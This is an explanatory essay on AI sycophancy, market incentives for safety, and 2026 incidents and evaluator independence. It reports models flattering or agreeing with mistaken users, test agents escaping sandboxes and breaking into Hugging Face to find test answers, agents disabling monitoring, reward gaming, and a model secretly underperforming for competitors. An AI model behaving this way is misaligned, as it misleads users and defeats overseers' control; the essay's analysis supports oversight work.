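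The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, or 7.4 on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

Any further training might have made the models less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The training process therefore doesn't seem to have caused the warm models' extra errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

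Standard tests would not have revealed most of the damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A buyer who compared those scores would have little reason to suspect that the warm version was worse at correcting a worried patient.

This training used no raters, since the models learned to copy rewritten text. The experiment therefore shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but not that people's preferences push models in that direction. Deployers can cause a weaker version of the problem through instructions alone. When Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed three models to be warm, the effects were smaller and less consistent, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. A hospital that tells its chatbot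 to sound kind should then retest it, including with questions from patients who are upset or mistaken.

### How user ratings affected GPT-4o

The flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how something similar can happen in a real product. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula above, b rose relative to a.

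OpenAI's user trial had good results, but it was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the new version. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to earn more of them in a trial, whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm before it restored the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

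The update also broke OpenAI's published rules against sycophancy in its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. But a learned habit can lead a model to flatter users as easily as anything we would call a goal.

It is unclear from this case how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases. It also said it would hold back a model over hallucination, deception or personality problems even if users in trials liked it.

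### What did users miss when GPT-4o was gone?

GPT-4o remained popular after the update was withdrawn. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) recounts that when GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, thousands of people protested under #keep4o, calling GPT-4o "warm" and its successors "cold" and "robotic". OpenAI had removed the April update long before, so the protests don't show that people wanted that degree of flattery back.

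Keeman and Keeman tested whether the newer models really had less empathy. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten user messages each, ran each five times with three OpenAI models, and had an automated judge score the replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
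| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The other two rows show real changes, with the newer models better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average crisis score was 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

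Users felt that the models had lost empathy, but the measured change was in safety. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies were less consistent, so people remembered the occasional brilliant one. This is a guess, since they interviewed no users. Also, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, but it did not attract a following. They respond that few members of the public chatted with o4-mini.

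The measurement may instead be flawed. The automated judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody has compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room for differences to appear. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, so many of the protesters may have been comparing GPT-4o with a different model. They may also have used "empathy" to mean a tone or rhythm that the judge wasn't scoring.

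### Leaderboards built on votes

Wen and colleagues note that companies use Chatbot Arena's public votes to evaluate, train and advertise models, though the voters are often untrained, anonymous and quick. If a company trains a model on these votes and then cites its rank, the rank has the same weakness as OpenAI's user trial. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on Arena votes won more approval without answering more questions correctly, and would probably have ranked higher on a leaderboard too.

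The leaderboard's operators introduced a correction for style in 2024. A basic ranking gives each model a strength and assumes that the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. The corrected version adds a term for visible style, such as length, headings, lists and bold type:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c·(style of A − style of B)

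The votes themselves determine c. Suppose A wins 57% of its votes against B, which is a log-odds of 0.28, but A's answers are longer. If that much extra length typically adds 0.40 to the log-odds, A's strength is 0.12 below B's, and A would win only about 47% of votes if their answers were equally long.

The correction covers only features that a program can count. It would not catch invented evidence or consistent arguments for false conclusions, which the models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues used to win approval. It may also remove deserved credit, since a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needs. Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly fewer errors in longer answers, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters.

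### When preferences and safety agree

People's preferences are often a good guide. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and votes on Chatbot Arena predicted safety on clinical cases about as well as a difficult science test did. GPT-4o, the model that users fought to keep, was also the best of the three at avoiding unsafe advice. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 on that measure, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users may have taken its frequent advice to see a doctor as care.

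Companies can also correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making a model more sycophantic, while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. Suppose the confident wrong answer in the earlier example agreed with the user. Subtracting 0.4 from its reward would give both answers a reward of 1.4, and the model would keep giving the wrong one 30% of the time, however strongly training optimised for the reward. A model that was sycophantic before training would therefore stay sycophantic.

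For some tasks, a company can replace raters with an automatic check, such as a program's tests or a proof checker. This avoids rewarding answers that merely impress people, but only if the check is thorough. The programming model that misled students had also trained on automatic tests, and it learned to pass two easy ones. Other tasks, such as giving advice about a marriage, have no automatic check.

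Even a simple instruction can help. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a chatbot not to merely agree reduced replies affirming a user's delusions by 73.8%. But the users were simulated, so they couldn't quit out of annoyance. People in Hall and Hart's experiment liked the chatbot that challenged them less, even though they felt they had learned more from it, so a company that gave its model such an instruction might see the model's ratings fall.

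## Does the market reward AI companies for safety or for seeming safe?

A chatbot that challenges its users may get lower ratings, so a company needs some other reason to build one. Customers could give it one by paying more for safety, but only if they can recognise it. In the 1970s, economists developed several ideas about markets where buyers can't see quality, and each explains part of the market for AI.

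### Quality that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example is used cars, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer doesn't. For an AI example with invented numbers, suppose half of all suppliers sell a carefully tested product that is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $75 to provide. The other half sell a careless one that is worth $40 and costs $30. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. Careful suppliers lose money at that price and leave. Only careless products remain, so buyers will then pay no more than $40.

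*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies Akerlof's used-car argument to organisations that adopt language models. An organisation can't see how well aligned a model is before adopting it, much as a car buyer can't see a worn gearbox. Unlike Akerlof's seller, who knows about the gearbox, an AI company may not know how its own model behaves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in to its agents.

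A used car's faults are already there when it goes on sale, while an AI company chooses how much to spend on safety. The greater danger with AI is probably that careful companies will stay in the market and spend less on the safety work buyers can't see, rather than that they will leave.

Some qualities of a product or service stay hidden from the buyer even after the purchase. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) calls these *credence* qualities. In their example, a surgeon removes a patient's appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so never learns whether the operation was necessary. A symptom missing from an AI-drafted medical note can stay hidden in the same way. Users quickly notice other faults, such as code that doesn't run.

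The comparison with surgery is too pessimistic in one respect. A patient has their appendix removed only once, but thousands of organisations use the same AI model, so someone can collect their results and measure what no single customer could see. Outside researchers did this for Epic's sepsis model, although many hospitals kept using the old version for years.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how good sellers can set themselves apart. In a simple version, employers pay 2 to workers with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Education makes nobody more productive, but each year of it costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker 0.5. If employers require more than one year, less able workers won't study, because it would cost them more than the extra pay. More able workers will study as long as the requirement is below two years. A requirement between one and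 two years therefore reliably identifies the more able workers.

A safety signal works only if it is harder for worse candidates to send than for better ones, so being expensive isn't enough. A test by outside evaluators with full access to a model could work this way, since a company with a badly behaved model would have to fix it or accept a poor result. A long safety report is a weaker signal because a careless company can write one almost as easily as a careful one. Public benchmarks lose their value as signals if suppliers can train for them. Kaltenpoth and Müller suggest that organisations also run their own attacks on candidate models to see how they respond, which suppliers would find harder to prepare for.

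After the purchase, a customer can monitor the system or give the supplier an incentive to behave well. In one of Kaltenpoth and Müller's examples, a bonus tied to user satisfaction stops project managers from delivering poor software just to meet a deadline. The same incentive can backfire with AI. When OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o partly for users' thumbs-up ratings, the model became more sycophantic.

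### When does safety work pay?

Whether a company gains more from safety work or from polish depends on how strongly buyers respond to measurements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deployer gives each supplier a score:

score = w·(measured safety) + (1 − w)·(impression)

The score gives measured safety a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and impression a weight of 1 − w. A unit of safety work adds 5 points to measured safety and 1 to impression. A unit of polish, such as a friendlier tone or a better demonstration, costs the same but adds 4 points to impression and none to measured safety. Safety work therefore raises the score by 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w, and polish raises it by 4(1 − w) = 4 − 4w.

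| Weight on measured safety (w) | Gain from safety work | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.375 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Safety work pays better only when w is above 0.375. Below that, a company that cares only about its score will choose polish.

The weight w reflects what changes a buyer's choice, which may differ from what the buyer calls important in a survey. If suppliers publish no comparable results, w is effectively zero even for buyers who want them. Independent tests of several suppliers, local evaluation, and purchasing rules that require test results all raise w.

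A minority of strict buyers can be enough to make safety work pay better. If 30% of a company's sales come from buyers with a w of 0.8 and the rest from buyers with a w of 0.2, the average w is 0.38, so safety work pays slightly better. It also helps if buyers can see the work. If a unit of safety work added 2 points to impression instead of 1, it would pay better at any w above about 0.29.

The example leaves out liability, repeat purchases and staff motives, any of which could reverse the result. At w = 0.2, a unit of polish is worth 1.4 points more than a unit of safety work, but safety work would be worth more if each unit also prevented legal costs worth over 1.4 points. Customers who discover a fault may not buy again, though this gives a company no reason to fix faults that customers will never discover. Staff may insist on safety work that brings in no sales, or leave a company that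 neglects it.

The example also includes only buyers, and an AI system can harm people who never bought it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

The incidents of 2026 concern how AI models behave while pursuing a task, not how accurate their answers are. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents taking a difficult test of hacking skill in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, got online and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test.

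Two days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, Anthropic began searching records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. One of the three models recognised that a target was real and continued anyway. Another convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped once it realised that its target was real.

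Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In Darby and Karni's terms, even the victims couldn't judge how safely Anthropic had run its tests, so its customers couldn't either.

### Did customers react?

Anthropic disclosed its incidents in the same quarter that its growth slowed. The timing alone can't show that the incidents reduced its sales, and Mowshowitz offered other explanations for the slowdown.

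Steady sales after the incidents wouldn't show that buyers ignore safety, because the incidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. If both companies are right, a hospital that learned about the incidents could reasonably keep using either product. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's advice to deployers, argues that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

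A different dispute provides better evidence of customers' influence. In June, Anthropic began keeping data from its most advanced models for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic announced a replacement on 1 September. Customers will be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts, and automated monitoring will send warnings to them, with no review by Anthropic's staff.

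Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and doesn't charge for it. Buyers can therefore make an AI company do expensive safety work when they know what they want and can check that they got it. A bank can verify who holds its data and the encryption keys, but it has no equivalent way to verify that a model won't deceive anyone.

Customers' demands for better protection of their data also temporarily weakened a safeguard for everyone else. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Anthropic's advanced Fable models without any data retention, even though Anthropic itself argues that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data.

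### Lawsuits and regulators

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and either ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. He also says that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. But OpenAI says in its August report that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

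Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and take any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business.

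The size of the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted each of the 53 or so unpublished incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $265,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's spending decisions. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either amount.

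In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has been transparent about it.

Officials elsewhere have also put pressure on OpenAI. Fifteen states want more information about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*.

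The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in the autumn. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing.

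### New safeguards

Both companies changed how they work within weeks, long before any court or regulator could force them to. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it was preparing for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

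Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company also built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It asked its testing partners to confirm that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

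A pause is expensive, but it is a poor signal in Spence's sense because a careless company would lose about as much as a careful one by stopping the same training run. The pauses therefore suggest that the companies took the problem seriously, but not that their models are now safe. Buyers learn more from outside investigations. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic said it was planning a review by METR.

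The incidents also fit the idea that companies protect what customers can see. OpenAI hadn't extended all the safeguards on its released models to these tests, and it wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning on them. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August, improved with lessons from the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Still, both companies had protected other internal work that customers never see, and they deliberately remove some safeguards in such tests to find out what a model can do. It seems at least as likely that they overlooked these tests as that they chose to neglect what customers couldn't see.

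### Do companies pay a price for disclosing incidents?

Critics used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a security tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that staff had let the test continue. The news site Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's later report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

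But California's case rests partly on what OpenAI left out. The allegation about 80 incidents and 27 disclosures could not be made against a company that had published all 80. Incomplete disclosure may also have played a part in Europe. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent its questions after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, before the disclosure, and its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks.

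A company could conclude from this that it should publish everything, or that it should write less down. Suppose a company loses 10 units by disclosing an incident, and 50 if it hides the incident and someone finds out. Hiding then has the lower expected loss only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If lawsuits based on the company's own reports raise the loss from disclosure to 30, hiding has the lower expected loss whenever that chance is below 60%. Penalties for disclosed incidents therefore encourage secrecy unless the penalties for hidden incidents, or the chance of finding them, also rise.

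OpenAI had little chance of keeping its incident secret, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of what a company will volunteer, because its victims hadn't noticed anything. But Anthropic's testing partner knew, and Anthropic may have expected the news to come out eventually. Going second was also easier, because Anthropic could praise OpenAI for publishing and point out that Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, had used a connection that was already open. Meta also disclosed similar incidents that summer, so one company's report may make the next less damaging.

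A company can also avoid deciding whether to report problems by not looking for them. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, so a company with the same rate that checked 1,000 runs at random would have about a 4% chance of finding at least one. Buyers don't know that every supplier has searched thoroughly, so they can't take silence as good news. A supplier that reports nothing may have safer models or may not have searched. A deployer who drops Anthropic for a rival that has reported nothing could end up with a worse supplier, and would give other companies a reason not to search.

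### Does a safety reputation discipline a company or excuse it?

A company known for safety has more to lose from a scandal than its rivals, so it has a reason to do real safety work. Anthropic reports that it did expensive work before the incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Customers could see little of this work at the time, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to impress them. But Anthropic published this account after the incidents, when it had a reputation to repair.

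The opposing view is that a reputation for safety lets a company do what suits it. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's staff sincerely believe they are the only ones who take the danger seriously enough, and that this belief excuses decisions that are also good for business, an overlap he ironically calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world".

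Thompson's best example is a restriction Anthropic introduced with its Fable 5 model in June. The model would secretly perform worse for anyone using it to help build a competing large language model. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but Thompson sees the restriction as a way to hold back competitors. He also argues that keeping customers' data for safety reasons could later become a reason to train on it, although Anthropic says it will never train on business customers' data without permission.

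Thompson thinks the same belief helps Anthropic recruit, because researchers can build a powerful technology while feeling responsible for the world's safety. He says many left OpenAI for Anthropic. If he is right, staff motives, which the spending example left out, give a company a commercial reason to care about safety. Those motives could also make the company less willing to doubt itself.

Anthropic's reputation didn't persuade outsiders to accept either policy. The company replaced the secret restriction with an open one, sending such requests to an older model and telling the user. It also redesigned data retention within three months because customers objected. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, which led the company to disable the model for everyone. But these setbacks don't refute Thompson, who worries mainly about what the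 company permits itself to do.

Other writers see the same overlap between safety and business but judge it differently. *Anthropic Has Solved Alignment*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong before Thompson's, argues that every move Anthropic makes serves both its interests and its mission, and that this is not hypocrisy. Reece (2026) quotes an earlier Stratechery update in which Thompson calls one decision "hard-nosed but understandable" business and says that Anthropic's supporters would see it as a regrettable safety measure.

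When a decision serves both safety and profit, it's hard to tell which one motivated it, so decisions where the two conflict are more informative. Anthropic's disclosure of intrusions that the victims hadn't noticed is probably the clearest example. Slowing AI development is another. In August, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate the pace of development, to guard against a race to the bottom. If it expected customers to reward a company for slowing down alone, it would have less need for its rivals to agree. A sceptic could reply that an agreed slowdown would also protect whichever company was ahead.

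## How should alignment evidence be reported to the people who deploy AI?

AI companies need to report test results in a form that buyers can use, because even an accurate figure can mislead them. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital manager could easily misread this as the model getting more than half of all questions wrong.

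The rate has a narrower meaning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, which include partly correct answers and refusals to answer. It shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. To find how often a model is wrong overall, a reader also needs its accuracy:

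wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

If GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 60% of the questions correctly, its 59% hallucination rate would mean it gave wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, or 23.6% of all questions. If it had answered 80% correctly, the same rate would mean wrong answers to 11.8% of all questions.

The published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are enough to calculate its hallucination rate. The model answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, and its hallucination rate was about 57%. It had the best net score on the test but a hallucination rate close to Astra's.

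A low rate can also mislead, because a model that knows little can achieve one by refusing to answer most questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8%. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with an invented model that is fairly knowledgeable but very cautious.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
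|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (rounded) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Invented cautious model | 60 | 2 | 38 | 5% | 58 |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which favours Claude. If a deployer thinks a wrong answer does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the cautious model is the better choice. Given the same results, a student revising for a quiz might choose Claude, and a hospital pharmacy might choose the cautious model.

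Wrong answers also differ in severity, but an incorrect date and an incorrect drug dose each count as one error. Artificial Analysis handles this better in its version of a legal test from Harvey, the supplier that Charles Russell Speechlys chose. A piece of legal work gets no credit if it contains a *material* hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

The setting also matters. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A hospital tool that looks up each answer in the hospital's drug guidelines could do much better than the model does from memory, or could make different errors, such as misreading the guideline. Scores also aren't comparable over time, because the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become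 too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it without having got worse.

### Two figures for one model

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported 4.2% for the same model. Both figures could be correct, because OpenAI used a different test, but a buyer can't convert one into the other without knowing what OpenAI counted as a hallucination and what total it divided by.

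OpenAI's figure also changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the company's 3 September launch announcement. The first copies gave 4.2%, a later one gave 2%, and by the next day the figure was 4.2% again. The figure for OpenAI's previous model went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. This explanation is reasonable, but a few points is a large variation when the rate itself is small. If a result can vary by two points, a reported 4.2% is consistent with anything from about 2% to about 6%, and the higher rate means nearly three times as many errors as the lower.

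Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the model's system card didn't give the number of test items. Without it, nobody outside the company can judge how much of the change was due to chance. On a test of 200 items, 4.2% and 2% would be about eight and four errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 10,000 items, they would be 420 and 200 errors, which would point to a real change in the model or the method.

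The announcement also reported each model's best score at any level of effort, but customers may pay for a different level from the one that produced that score. Outside testers found that Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set, and a product built on Astra might have neither set.

Some of the changes improved the scores of Anthropic's models on a health test, so they don't look like a simple attempt to make OpenAI's model look good. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and that companies should explain what changed in the test when they revise a score. Writing such an explanation would take almost no effort.

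### Where can deployers find evidence?

Test results reach deployers through several channels, including system cards. These channels differ in who pays, what the evidence covers and how much of it a buyer sees.

| Channel | Who usually pays | What it covers | What a deployer sees | Do deployers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The AI company | A model, in settings the company chose | The results the company publishes | Some analysts and journalists compare them; little evidence on buyers |
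| Independent evaluation | Donors or the AI company | Mostly severe risks from a model | Conclusions, with some evidence removed | Little evidence |
| Ranking or index | The organisation that publishes it | Many models on the same questions, or companies' practices | Scores, but often not all the questions | Product builders use rankings for rough comparisons |
| Certificate | The supplier | The supplier's procedures | A certificate or an auditor's report | Public agencies use certificates as a shortcut |
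| Local trial | The deployer | A product on the deployer's own cases | Everything the deployer recorded | Most US hospitals with predictive AI report some testing |

Of these five channels, only a local trial can show how a particular hospital's patients would fare. But each hospital has to pay for its own trial, and other hospitals may never learn the result.

Rankings are cheaper for buyers, and every model answers the same questions. Suppliers might train on public questions, but this doesn't seem to have distorted AA-Omniscience. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions, the correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. A buyer can therefore treat the ranking as a fair measure of the models' knowledge, but not of how a product built on one of them will behave.

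In *More than Marketing?* (2024), Amelia Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. The interviewees treated a benchmark as a sign of which model was better. Academics were mostly content with that, but people who built products or made policy often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, because the tests had unclear goals or didn't resemble real use. The product builders whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed largely agreed. Buyers who ignore a published score may therefore have judged correctly that the score doesn't measure what they need to know, rather than being swayed by impressions.

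Other indices grade companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and plans for controlling future systems. The highest grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+. A buyer can learn something from these grades about how seriously a supplier takes safety, but two products from one company get the same grade even if one is far less reliable.

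### Can an evaluator be independent of the company it evaluates?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and question the staff, which evaluators who only test the finished product can't do. Their work covers the model's behavior and goals as well as the company's safeguards.

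Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

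Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

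On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control, to accept no payment that depends on their findings, and to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture clearly fails the last condition. Several signatories also have a stake in the matter, because they head testing organisations that could compete for such work.

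Accenture's consulting business could create a bigger conflict of interest than its evaluation fee. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it might lose customers if it found that Claude was unsafe. In March, Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reported that Accenture expected rapid growth in its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir. The fee is probably not the main problem, because even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Consulting could also make Accenture a better evaluator, as Anthropic argues, because it knows how companies use these systems in practice. Deployers have to weigh that knowledge against the conflict of interest, which will be easier if Accenture publishes its methods and all its main findings.

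Anthropic has since added an evaluator with fewer commercial ties. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July incident. It also listed what the company wants from evaluators, including that they not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

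Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in the essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum depend on a small circle of wealthy donors and foundations with ties to the AI industry, and that staff move between the evaluators, the funders and AI companies. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

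*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence. Its check on employment misses evaluators who recently worked for the company being evaluated, once consulted for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may also fear that the company won't invite it back, and no rule about money can prevent that.

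These ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that any evaluation was lenient. METR has published findings that a company might have preferred to keep private. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Still, a company can fix such weaknesses and take credit for allowing the test. An evaluator would give better evidence of its independence by advising against a release and publishing that advice over the company's objections.

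### How much can an outside evaluator publish?

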